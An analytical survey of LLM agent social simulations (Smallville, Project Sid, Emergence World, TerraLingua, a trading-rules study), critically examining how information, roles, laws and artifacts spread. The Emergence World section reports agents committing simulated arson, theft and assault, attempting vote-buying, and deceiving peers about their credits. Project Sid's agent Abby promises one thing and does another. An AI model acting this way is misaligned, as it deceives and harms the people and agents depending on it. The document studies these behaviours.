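Park and colleagues seeded Sam's candidacy, Maria Lopez's crush on Klaus Mueller, and Isabella's plan for a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14. The first 50 or so acquaintances also came from the characters' opening paragraphs.

The agents did the rest without further instructions. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria, a close friend and regular customer, agreed to help, and that night she invited Klaus. Maria, Klaus and three other guests came the next day.

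The program does not store a joint plan for a party like this, so each guest needs an entry in its own memory stream with the right place and time. Tom's interview shows how such a plan can fail. He remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure whether there was a party. The program had retrieved his arrangement with her but not the record in which he first heard of the event.

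Park and colleagues interviewed the seven agents who had heard about the party but stayed away, out of twelve who had heard about it. Three cited conflicts, among them Rajiv, who said he was too busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to come that day. They had the invitation in memory, but agents in Smallville move around mostly according to their plan for the day, and these four had not added the party to theirs. The first three agents' reasons deserve some caution, because a model will usually give a plausible reason when asked, whether or not it influenced the earlier decision.

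### The party in later runs

The party results come from one run, so they could have been due to chance. Choi and colleagues partly checked them. They kept most of the original design but used GPT-4.1-mini, had the model reason in steps before nearly every decision, and replaced its yes-or-no choice about starting a conversation with a score from 0 to 10. The program turned that score into a probability, so a 7 meant a 70 percent chance of starting a conversation.

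The researchers wanted to know how the threat of disease affects social life. On the night of February 13, they split each of three runs into two copies. Every agent in one copy read a newspaper article about swine flu before planning the next day, while agents in the other copy did not. The first run also had a third copy, in which the article was about diabetes, which is not infectious. Just before the party, the researchers read the agents' memories to count how many knew about it.

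| Town | Knew of the party | Came |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, one run | 13 | 5 |
| Choi and colleagues, no article, average of three runs | 12.67 | 7.33 |
| Choi and colleagues, diabetes article, one run | 13 | 7 |
| Choi and colleagues, flu article, average of three runs | 10.67 | 1.33 |

The news reached about half the town each time, so the original figure of 13 was probably not a fluke. Attendance varied much more. With the flu article, awareness fell only slightly while the number of guests fell sharply, which shows that an agent can hold a record of an invitation and still not attend. Choi and colleagues conclude that the agents chose to stay away. That explanation fits the first run, in which Isabella held the party and one guest came, compared with eight in the copy without the article. In the other two, Isabella had postponed the party, so no one could attend.

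Isabella told customers about the postponement during the day, including Eddy, who asked her to let him know the new date. In the third run, one agent missed the news and turned up at the café. Its memory still held the old plan while Isabella's held the new one, so she had to explain the change.

The flu runs also bear on the second half of the definition, that records of a relationship should change behaviour. Agents who had read the article were 11.5 percentage points less likely to start conversations with agents they knew at the start of the simulation, and 23.2 points less likely to start them with agents they did not know. A shared history seems to have made them less wary of each other. However, some of the agents who knew each other live together, so the smaller drop may partly reflect that it makes less sense to avoid a housemate.

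One way to gauge how much the spread depended on the agents' elaborate memories is to simulate it without them. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced the agents with two simple formulas. One gave the probability that an agent who knows about the party tells an acquaintance, which rises with how close they are, and the other gave the probability that an informed agent attends. Itkin fitted both formulas to decisions by a DeepSeek model and ran them for two simulated days on an invented network of 25 people. When each person had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 people heard about the party and 4.5 attended.

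Those results are close to Smallville's 13 and 5, even though Itkin's agents did not reflect and remembered little more than that someone had told them. Smallville's totals are therefore weak evidence for the full architecture. Itkin's totals also depend heavily on who can talk to whom. The news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when everybody could talk to everybody. Itkin acknowledges not having Smallville's actual network and does not claim to reproduce the exact number. The choice of six acquaintances looks a little convenient, because the published network densities imply that Smallville's agents began with about four and ended with almost 18. Itkin's fixed network also leaves out the new acquaintances through whom some of the news may have travelled.

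### Speech and action in PIANO

Smallville's program determines what an agent will do before the model writes what the agent says, so the words follow from the decision. The agents in *Project Sid* have to respond in real time in Minecraft, where a slow decision about long-term goals should not stop an agent from answering a neighbour or escaping danger. PIANO's parallel modules make this possible, but they also allow an agent to say one thing and do another.

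*Project Sid* describes an agent, Bob, who asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. The module that writes Abby's speech generates the reply "Sure thing!", while the module that chooses her actions sends her off to explore. Bob has a record of Abby's promise, but Abby has no record of intending to keep it, so Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. Such errors can compound.

One remedy would be to have a single model call produce both the words and the action. Altera's researchers reject this because it would not scale to agents that also have to coordinate their gaze, facial expression and limbs. PIANO instead leaves high-level decisions to one module, the Cognitive Controller. The other modules run at their own speeds, and some use small, fast neural networks instead of a language model. A bottleneck passes selected information from the shared Agent State to the controller,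 which broadcasts its decisions to the other modules. If the controller decides that Abby will explore, her speech module receives that decision before generating her reply to Bob, so she can turn him down.

The bottleneck also lets the designers control what an agent pays attention to. For example, they can make agents very sociable by ensuring that information from the social module always gets through. So when PIANO agents take a great interest in one another, this is partly the result of an engineering choice. It is hard to tell how much the controller itself helps, because even the stripped-down baseline kept it, along with memory and the module that carries out actions.

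### Likeability among 50 agents

The researchers tested the social module by removing it. In a small experiment, a character called Lila spoke to an agent first with affection, then with annoyance, then with affection again. The agent's notes about her followed these changes only when it had the module. In another experiment, a chef with a limited supply of food gave more of it to the characters he thought valued him most. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent's record of another agent can change its behaviour, since the chef had to decide who got food.

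Next, they put 50 agents with distinct personalities into Minecraft for over four hours, let them talk to whomever they liked, and described the resulting relationships as long-term. The run was short compared with the one in *Emergence World* (2026), which lasted 15 days of real time.

The researchers tested whether agents judged one another correctly by comparing each agent's "true likeability" with its "perceived likeability". A language model produced both ratings using the same prompt. It based true likeability on the personality traits the experimenters had written for the agent, and perceived likeability on what other agents had written about that agent in their summaries. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents that at least five others had formed an opinion of.

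| Agents | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Correlation (*r*) | Agents included (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With social modules | 0.373 | 0.269 to 0.476 | 0.81 | 31 |
| Without social modules | 0.161 | 0.093 to 0.229 | 0.62 | 39 |

A slope of 1 would mean that a one-point difference in agents' traits corresponded to a one-point difference in other agents' opinions of them. With social modules, the difference in opinions was about a third of a point. On the fitted line, an unpleasant agent with a true rating of 2 would get a perceived rating of about 5.1, and a pleasant one with a true rating of 8 would get 7.3. Without the modules, the two would get 4.6 and 5.6, so almost everyone would seem neutral. Agents without the modules still learned something about each other, but clearly less than agents with them.

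*Project Sid* also states that the judgement became more accurate as more agents took part in it. The correlation did rise, from 0.65 for agents with at least one observer to 0.91 for agents with at least eleven. But the slope, which *Project Sid* uses as its measure of accuracy over time, stayed between 0.35 and 0.39. More observers made the ranking of agents more reliable but left the opinions about as muted. Averaging could explain this, since individual errors cancel out. The researchers mention both averaging and gossip as possible explanations.

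Language models acted out the traits, wrote the other agents' impressions, and rated both the traits and the impressions. No person judged whether any agent was likeable. The test can still show that information about a personality passed through conversations into other agents' notes and stayed there until the end of the run. It is weaker evidence that agents liked one another, because it does not measure how they behaved.

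It also averages opinions about each agent, whereas a relationship involves a particular pair. For pairs, the researchers compared how each agent felt about the other. The feelings were mostly similar, but some agents felt warmly about others who did not feel the same way. These pairs still have a relationship by the definition, since each agent has a record of the other and may act on it, but the two records differ on how good the relationship is. Introverted agents had fewer relationships.

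### Memes in towns and countryside

In the single run with 500 agents, the researchers studied ideas rather than feelings. About 200 agents started in six small towns and the rest in the surrounding countryside. The researchers counted memes, by which they meant ideas or themes that recurred among the agents, such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation".

Agents in towns produced more memes per head than those in the countryside. Popular topics differed between towns, with environmental themes in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, and each topic rose and fell in popularity at different times. *Project Sid* concludes that memes need a certain population density to spread.

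It is unclear, however, whether the researchers counted what agents said or what they intended. According to the main text, a language model converted conversations into memes. According to the methods section, it summarized the agents' goals into a list of topics, and the researchers then searched each agent's goals for keywords from those topics. An agent can have a goal without mentioning it to anyone, in which case no other agent could have picked up the idea from it.

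Even if the memes did come from speech, counting them does not show that they spread. Agents in towns meet more people and so probably talk more, which would raise the count even if every agent came up with its own ideas. Adjusting for population does not correct for this. The towns may also have differed from the start. Each had about 33 agents with randomly generated personalities, and a few pranksters could have started out in Clearwater by chance. All the agents knew that Woodhaven was in a forest, which might lead a language model to talk about trees even if no other agent had mentioned them. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have to trace who heard an idea from whom, as Park and colleagues did for the party.

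The first two of the 13 memes listed in *Project Sid* are the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings. The paper describes the memes as spontaneous, but the experimenters had planted the church. The last meme, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is the model's name for agents relying too heavily on one resource, which looks more like a shared fault in the agents than a piece of culture.

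### Pastafarian priests

The church belongs to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that the researchers introduced to track how a single idea spread through the population. They placed 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook, whose written traits described them as passionate believers who were determined to convert as many people as possible and could not stop inviting them.

The researchers identified converts by the words they used. Any other agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert. An agent who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Agents could move up from unconverted to indirect to direct, but never down.

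On these rules, the number of converts cannot fall. Let *t*ᵢ be the time when agent *i* first says one of the keywords. The number of converts at time *t* is then

*C*(*t*) = the number of agents with *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

Agents can join this group but not leave it, and the same is true of direct converts alone. The number of indirect converts can fall, but only when some of them become direct converts. *Project Sid* reports that conversions steadily increased, but the total could not have fallen. It is more informative that the total had not levelled off after two hours, because this means new agents were still picking up the words.

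An agent can also mention an idea without believing in it. An agent that tells a priest it doesn't want to hear any more about the Spaghetti Monster still counts as a direct convert for the rest of the run. Under a similar rule in Smallville, Tom would have counted as a supporter of Sam Moore's campaign after telling Isabella that he didn't like Sam. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by claiming only that agents knew about the candidacy.

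Some of the evidence is stronger than the headline count. The researchers recorded when each convert first heard a keyword and from whom, so they could trace the religion from agent to agent, which they could not do with the memes. Minecraft has no pasta, so the keywords are less likely to have come up by accident. Some converts kept using the keywords often, so for them the subject lasted beyond one conversation.

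Counting the agents who had used a keyword in the past ten minutes would have shown whether interest lasted, because that count can fall. Interviews could have distinguished believers from agents who were only complaining. Silencing the priests halfway through would also have helped. They kept preaching because of their traits, so the run cannot show whether the converts would have kept the religion going without them.

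## Roles, laws and votes as tests of what an institution is

An institution here means a rule or role that many agents act on and that does not depend on any one agent's memory. A law, for example, is supposed to outlast the people who proposed it, whereas Pastafarianism might have faded without its priests.

Suppose everyone on Ana's street puts the bins out on Thursday. If they do so only because Ana has the rule in her file and reminds them every week, the practice ends when someone deletes her file, so it is not an institution. If a sign at the corner gives the day, or if every household has it on record and tells newcomers, the practice can continue without her. A sign that everybody ignores is not an institution either. Nor is the code in the signalling game, because it could not have survived the loss of either agent's notes.

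Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, defines institutions more broadly, as the rules that determine who can contact whom, what they can signal, in what order they act, how information becomes public, and how separate choices combine into a collective result. By that definition, Smallville's limit on how far agents can see is an institution, although no agent there knows about it. The narrower sense is more useful for finding out what agents can sustain on their own, while the broader one draws attention to how much the experimenters decide before a run starts.

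An experiment with laws can test three abilities. Agents may obey a rule that the experimenters wrote, amend it through a procedure that the experimenters also wrote, or invent both the rule and the procedure. Ana's neighbours obey the rule if they follow the sign. They amend it if they vote to change the day to Friday, using a majority-vote procedure written on the sign. They invent both if they start with no sign, agree on a day because the pavement is full of bins, and decide how it can be changed later.

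### Thirty villagers without jobs

In a *Project Sid* experiment, 30 identical agents became farmers, guards and engineers without being assigned jobs. *Project Sid* gave every agent the same memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave and the town hall, the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village, and the same trait of preferring to work alone.

Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program prompted the model to choose a subgoal for each agent. The prompt contained the village's goal, the agent's traits, its current subgoal and summaries of what the other agents were doing. The subgoal influenced the agent's intentions, which the program translated into actions in Minecraft. After the run, GPT-4o inferred a role from each set of five consecutive subgoals, a span of less than a minute.

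Without the social module, roles did not just stop lasting but also became more alike. The researchers measured the variety of roles by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents in role *i*. With base-2 logarithms, a village of 30 farmers has an entropy of 0, and a village with five agents in each of six roles has an entropy of 2.58. Entropy does not measure whether roles last, because two agents who swap jobs every minute leave it unchanged. The evidence for lasting roles comes from charts of each agent's role over time.

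Part of that stability probably comes from the prompt, which instructs the model to keep the same subgoal unless the agent has none or has already accomplished it. One farmer's subgoal was to ensure a stable food supply for the village. An agent can never finish doing that, so once the farmer had this subgoal, the prompt was in effect an instruction to stay a farmer. *Project Sid* does not specify whether the agents without the social module received the same prompt instruction. If they did, the instruction cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

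The researchers also changed the village's goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only when the goal was a military society, and curators and collectors only when it was an artistic village. These differences could have arisen without any interaction between agents, since a language model can already list the jobs in a military society. The way agents divided the jobs among themselves is better evidence of interaction, because it depended on the module that let them keep track of each other.

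The role labels are loose. One agent counted as an engineer because it wanted to build an automated farm, and the researchers concede that "farmer" would fit as well. They therefore compared the labels with what agents did. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards crafted fences, so the subgoals did affect behaviour. But the researchers scaled the action counts both within and across roles, which can make a rare action look as typical of a role as a common one.

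The researchers could have tested whether "farmer" was an institution in this village by removing a farmer. If another agent had noticed that nobody was growing food and taken over, the role would have existed apart from the agent who held it. The prompt tells each agent what the others are doing, so this was possible, but the researchers did not try it. Of the three abilities, the experiment comes closest to testing invention, because nobody gave the agents a list of jobs. But the agents came up with only a division of labour, and no rule obliged anyone to keep to it.

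### A tax on a timetable

The tax experiment began with a written constitution that required 25 constituents to deposit 20 percent of their inventory in a community chest during each tax season, a 20-second window that began when the program sent a signal. The constituents had occupations such as builder, miner or guard. Three influencers campaigned for or against taxes, and an election manager in a remote place ran the vote. Each run followed the same timetable.

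| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 600 | Five tax seasons under the original constitution |
| 300 | Constituents and influencers comment on the constitution |
| 360 | The election manager turns the comments into amendments |
| 420 | Constituents vote |
| 480 | The election manager has revised the constitution |
| 600 | All agents receive the new version |
| 600 to 1,200 | Five tax seasons under the new constitution |

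A builder called Axel, for example, starts with 60 planks, logs and stones, so his first payment at 20 percent would be 12 items. If he gathered nothing new, five payments would leave him with about a third of what he started with.

The experimenters' program held the constitution as text and inserted it into the agents' prompts, so it was not an object that agents could find in the village. (The only storage place *Project Sid* names is S3, a cloud service that held the agents' comments.) The election manager, which ran on GPT-4o, drafted the amendments and rewrote the text after the vote. The program then sent the new version to everyone, so no constituent had to remember the law or hear about it from a neighbour. If someone had wiped Axel's memory, the program could have given him the text again. The law therefore did not depend on any one agent's memory, but it depended on the experimenters'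 program throughout.

Before the vote, constituents paid about 20 percent in tax, as the constitution required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, they then voted for a rate of 5 to 10 percent, and payments fell to 9 percent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The researchers ran each version four times, and average payments moved in the same directions.

The lower rate came from the experimenters, who had given an anti-tax influencer called Thorin the opinion that 20 percent was incredibly high and that the rate should be around 5 to 10 percent. Influencers could also comment on the constitution, so the figure could have gone straight from Thorin to the election manager, though the constituents still had to vote for it. The run shows that a number written into a few agents' traits can become law and change what everyone pays, but not that agents can work out for themselves how much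 tax their village needs.

In the most informative runs, the researchers froze the constitution. The influencers campaigned as before, but the agents could not amend the text, and tax payments stayed the same. Arguments for lower taxes were therefore not enough to make constituents pay less, though they did change their behaviour when the written rate changed. In Smallville, by contrast, news of Isabella's party had to spread through conversations between agents.

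In another set of runs, the constitution could change but the agents lacked their social, goal and grounding modules. Payments rose in the second half whichever kind of influencer was present. The researchers conclude that the missing modules are necessary for influence to spread among constituents. It is unclear from the payments alone whether these agents voted differently or voted for a lower rate and then ignored it.

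No one enforced the tax, and evading it carried no penalty. The researchers left out police because agents that enforce laws would have been more complicated to build, though in several runs the guard chose to stand by the chests. The agents that paid may have done so simply because language models are trained to follow instructions. A signal marked when to pay, and the constitution set the amount. If people gave up a fifth of their goods every two minutes under those conditions, it would suggest remarkable support for the tax. A harder test would have made paying conflict with an agent's own goal, for example by taxing the materials that a builder needed to finish a house.

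The first ten minutes of a run test whether agents obey a law, and the second ten test whether they can amend it. The researchers write that agents should eventually develop and codify their own rules, and that they supplied existing laws as a step towards this. They add that their agents lack strong drives such as survival, curiosity and community. They also think their societies cannot show how democracy or money arises from nothing, because the models learned from human writing. This last limit seems too strict. Human founders also copy constitutions, and agents that set up a vote where none existed would have invented an institution in their own world, even if the idea was old. The agents in this experiment had no reason to set up a vote because they already had one.

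### Five towns with one constitution

*Emergence World* gave agents more time and much more power. Its developer, Emergence AI, which sells agent systems, ran five parallel towns of ten agents each for 15 days of real time, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. Most of these are cheaper variants rather than their makers' best models.

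Agents steadily lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by presenting their achievements to one another and voting on who deserved a grant.

Each town started with the same five-article constitution, which included a procedure for amending it. Any agent could submit a proposal at the town hall, and it passed if 70 percent voted for it. A language model that the residents could not see then carried out the decision. It could rewrite the constitution, add a new tool for everyone, create a resident or delete one. Emergence AI calls some of these changes irreversible, and an agent removed by vote stays gone even if every voter forgets why. The company's own web page on *Emergence World* describes an agent called Mira who cast the deciding vote for her own removal, which she described in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves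 coherence".

The program enforced some of the towns' rules. For example, it only accepted votes cast at the town hall, so agents could not vote from home. Other rules existed only as text. The prompts and tool descriptions prohibited violence, theft and arson, but agents had working tools for punching someone, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Only these written rules can show whether an agent obeys, because agents were able to break them. The researchers included the tools to see whether agents would use them.

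The next table shows one run per town. The crime counts, which cover punches, thefts and fires, come from the company's web page. The proposal counts come from Gizmodo for Gemini and GPT-5-mini, and from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* for Grok and the mixed town. The rest comes from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | Articles added |
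|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 55 to 85% | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 10 | High | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | None cast | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | Near 55% | 15 |

The Grok town lasted about four days. On the first evening, Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back at once, and within about an hour and a quarter Flora had stolen Anchor's credits. The GPT-5-mini town died out within seven days for a different reason. Its agents did not do what they needed to survive. They did very little of anything, and never voted on either of their proposals, so the town's low crime figure is poor evidence of obedience.

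In the Claude town, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public research claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. Some of the ideas came from the prompts. Flora proposed the tax, and her role description included instructions to push for taxes, bounties and penalties and to work towards an economy "where doing nothing is expensive". Another agent's role included proposing controversial laws. The original constitution already required verifiable evidence for any discovery to be recognized.

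The towns therefore tested whether agents would amend a constitution, and the Claude agents did so readily. They went further than the voters in *Project Sid*, who chose among amendments that the election manager had drafted. With reputation scores, the Claude agents also added a procedure that the original constitution lacked. This is a small step towards invention, although they passed it with a voting system they had been given.

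Emergence AI's researchers consider an approval rate above 85 percent a sign of rubber-stamping, and the prompt had told agents not to vote for everything. The Claude town's 98 percent approval rate may partly result from the voting rule. The proposer was automatically counted as voting in favour, so a proposal needed six more votes, and it passed as soon as it got them. The 332 votes on 58 proposals average 5.7 per proposal. If voting closed when a proposal passed, agents who would have opposed it may have arrived too late.

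The researchers acknowledge that a count of new articles also does not show whether anyone followed them. The tax on inactivity, for example, may never have raised any credits. *Project Sid* did measure what agents paid, but it gave them the tax instead of having them create one.

In the mixed town, what agents believed sometimes differed from the official record or from what had happened. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" although the vote had rejected it and the record contained no such law. If most of the town had believed her and acted on it, however, it would have worked as a rule until somebody checked. In another case, agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors prepared a welcome procedure and published a letter to the newcomer. Lux never appeared, because the hidden administrator had not carried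 out the decision.

Agents also tried to trade votes, and in the Grok town alone they made about 25 offers to buy one. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed deals. In one, two agents voted for each other's proposals, and in the other, the recipient gave the money back. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. The rules prohibited deception too, but the table does not count it as a crime. In 18 messages, agents in that town asked for a credit and claimed to have none left while they still held some. Agents often sent the same claim to several others, so these messages come from only a few episodes.

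### The same model among different neighbours

Emergence AI's researchers also compared what percentage of each model's actions broke the rules when its agents shared a town with agents run by other models.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

They call the pattern normative drift and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Grok's agents changed the most, breaking the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in their own, but this may partly reflect a change in their roles. In its own town, Grok played all ten characters, including Anchor, the "conflict mediator", whose role description recommended physical confrontations. In the mixed town it played three, and Gemini played Anchor. A fairer comparison would use the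 same three characters in both towns.

The increase for Claude comes from a single episode. Flora, whom Gemini played in the mixed town, burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and burned the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened her and stole from her twice. Those were his only violations in 4,122 actions. He had none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, where nobody set fire to his house. Retaliation is a simpler explanation than the company's suggestion, on its web page, that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Stealing from agents who had not harmed him would have been better evidence of learning, but Kade did not do that. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, committed no violations.

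The mixed town's crime count levelled off in the second week. The paper suggests that saturation or growing restraint may explain this, but according to the web page, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. The totals also differ, as the web page gives 352 crimes and the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of those 237.

The researchers ran each configuration several times and published one representative run of each, but did not give the exact number. They report that the general outcome was the same every time while the figures varied, and they decline to rank the models on this basis. Fortune (2026) called the Claude town the most socially stable. That fairly describes the published run, but one run is little evidence of how much the next might differ.

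The company also argues on its web page that developers cannot reliably constrain agents through neural networks alone and need formally verified safety architectures around them. It sells agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. However, it has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

### Changing only the rules

Emergence AI kept the rules the same and changed the models. Chupilkin did the reverse in a much smaller world, a market with four buyers and four sellers who could each trade one item per period. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. A trade produces a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The best possible result is three trades, with a total gain of

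(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

Chupilkin ran this market under five rules of exchange. For each rule, he ran ten separate five-period markets with each of four models. Values, costs and payoff instructions stayed the same.

| Rule | How agents trade | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed prices, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% |
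| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% |
| Posted offer | Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% |
| Posted bid | Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal per side | 56.4% |

Any traders would incur some of these losses. Under bilateral bargaining, chance may pair the buyer who values the item at 100 with the seller whose cost is 85, and their combined gain cannot exceed 15. Averaged over all possible pairings, even perfect bargainers would gain only 101.25, or 84 percent of the maximum. Random pairing therefore causes a loss of about 16 percentage points, and the agents lose another 28 by failing to agree on worthwhile trades.

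The rules also affected who benefited. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3 percent when buyers posted them. The side that set the price tended to make generous offers so that someone would accept them.

Which model performed best depended on the market's rules. In the call market, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 percent of the possible gain and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 63.8 percent. In the continuous double auction, Claude achieved 81.4 percent and Gemini 35.2 percent. Testing only one of these markets would have led to the wrong general conclusion about which model trades better.

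Chupilkin's experiment used a single small market with brief prompts, and the agents could not amend the rules. It also barely tested obedience, because the program corrected any bid above the buyer's value and any ask below the seller's cost. But if changing the rules can reverse the ranking of two models even in such a market, the differences among Emergence AI's towns may depend on the constitution they shared. With a different voting threshold, or with role descriptions that did not recommend confrontation, the Gemini town might have had fewer fires and the Claude town fewer laws.

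## Artifacts that outlast the agent that made them

In *Project Sid*, the experimenters' program preserved the constitution, but agents can also leave lasting things of their own. An artifact is an object or text that an agent makes in the shared world and that others can find even after its maker has moved on or died.

Suppose the bakery on Ana's street closes on Mondays. A line about this in Ana's file is private memory, because only her program loads it. The locked bakery door in the simulator's data is world state, and it stays locked whether or not anyone knows. If Ana pins a note about the closing day to the door, the note is an artifact. If the researchers then remove Ana, no program will load her line again, but Ruth can still read the note.

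The note is also part of the world state, since the simulator has to store it. It differs from the locked door because an agent made it and other agents can learn from it. A text file is private memory if one agent's program loads it and an artifact if other agents can open it, so the format does not determine which it is.

A stove that Isabella leaves burning in Smallville is a borderline case of an artifact. She caused the fire, others can see it, and it continues after she leaves, but she did not make an object or write anything. Other agents' memories of the stove can become outdated, because in Park and colleagues' design each agent remembers places and objects as it last saw them. An agent who left during the fire will still remember the stove as burning after someone has put it out.

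### Klaus's research paper and Isabella's journal

In Smallville, Klaus "is writing a research paper" and Isabella "is writing in her journal". The language model generates these actions as sentences, and the program turns them into something the game can display. It first finds a location for each action. The program stores the world as a tree, with the town at the root, areas such as houses and cafés below it, and objects such as tables and bookshelves as the leaves. Starting from the root, it prompts the model at each level to pick the area that best suits the action, until it reaches an object such as a desk in Isabella's room.

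The program then moves Isabella there and prompts the model for the new state of the object she is using. When she makes an espresso, for example, the coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The model also translates the action into emoji for human viewers, so a notebook and a writing hand appear above Isabella's head while she writes in her journal.

Park and colleagues describe no step that produces a journal entry. If Maria went to the desk that night, she could observe its state but would find nothing to read. Klaus's paper has no text either, only a mention in his memory stream that its subject is gentrification. If Maria asks him about his findings, the model will generate an answer from his records, perhaps with invented details, since embellished memories were among the most common errors in Park and colleagues' evaluation. If the researchers deleted Klaus, his research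 would survive only in what other agents remembered seeing or hearing.

### Minecraft without building

Minecraft seems better suited to artifacts, since players are known for the houses and castles they leave behind. But in *Project Sid*'s experiment on roles, the prompt that set the agents' goals included the words "CANNOT BUILD", so the agent labelled an engineer could not have built the automated farm it had as a goal.

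The agents still crafted items, such as the guards' fences, but a crafted fence stays in its maker's inventory until someone places it. The farmers' prepared land is a better candidate for a lasting artifact, because another farmer could plant it. In the tax experiment, the goods in the community chests stayed there after the taxpayer walked away. But the researchers measured what agents put in, not whether anyone took it out and used it, and an agent who found a dozen logs in a chest could tell little about who left them or why. The experiment's longest text, the constitution, was outside the game. A newcomer to either village would therefore have found very little to learn from.

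### TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which agents can leave texts for one another. The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each and at most 100 turns to live. Each turn uses one unit, and agents regain energy by stepping onto food. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or time. It can use 50 units to produce a child, which inherits its personality traits with random changes.

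On each turn, the program gives the model the agent's energy and remaining time, what the agent can see, and any messages from nearby agents. It also provides a memory that the agent rewrites every turn, keeping at most 250 tokens of it. The model then chooses one action for the agent, which can move, give or steal energy, reproduce, or create, edit, carry, hand over or destroy an artifact.

An artifact is a named text of up to 500 tokens that lies in a cell. Its maker sets how long it lasts, which can be forever. Other agents can see its name from a distance, but they can read its text only when they are in the same cell or carrying the artifact. All agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model.

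A run lasted 3,000 turns, or thirty full lifetimes, unless all the agents died first. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that, unlike many earlier systems, this environment is not reset between tasks, so later agents can use what earlier ones left. These artifacts included greetings, lists of food, survival guides, and a wiki on which agents recorded their contributions. In one run, a "command beacon" ordered everyone to report to a certain cell, and about a hundred turns later a "freedom manifesto" called such mandates outdated.

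In this world, a note can survive after the information in it is lost, because agents see positions relative to their own cell. "Food is at (6,6)" means six cells east and six north of where the writer stood. The note is correct for a reader in the same cell, provided no one has eaten the food. If an agent carries it to another cell, the wording stays the same but points to the wrong place.

Other texts were misleading from the start. Artifacts in TerraLingua are only text, but one called "energy share hub" was described as something agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy. Activating it would have done nothing. The agents' standard prompt may have encouraged such inventions, because it described artifacts as having effects for agents to discover. A similar "energy sharing portal" was more useful because it contained instructions to use the ordinary action for giving energy.

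### Eight versions of one world

The researchers compared eight versions of TerraLingua, running each five times. In the core version, food was scarce, and agents saw only the current and previous turns and were told in the prompt that they could choose their own goals. The next table gives averages for six versions. Lineage depth is the length of the longest chain in which each artifact builds on an earlier one.

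| Version | Difference from the core version | Turns survived | Artifacts per agent | Greatest lineage depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Creative | Prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 | Shown only in a chart |
| No motivation | Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 turns | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
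| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 turns | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |
| Inert | Agents cannot perceive artifacts after creating them | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |

In the other two versions, agents had no personality traits or had to pay 10 units of energy for each artifact.

Encouraging creativity nearly doubled the number of artifacts per agent, but these populations lasted barely longer than one lifetime. Writing used no energy, but it took up the agent's turn, and an agent that never eats starves after 50 turns. The agents in this version neglected food and almost never reproduced. Many of their artifacts probably outlasted their makers, but the populations soon died out, leaving no agents to read them.

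The inert version is the most useful comparison because artifacts existed but no one could read them. These populations showed fewer signs of shared memory and division of labour, and more aggression, but they also survived longest. The researchers suggest that this was because the agents had less to process. Spending no turns collecting or editing artifacts may also have helped. Access to earlier generations' writing did not help populations survive in this experiment.

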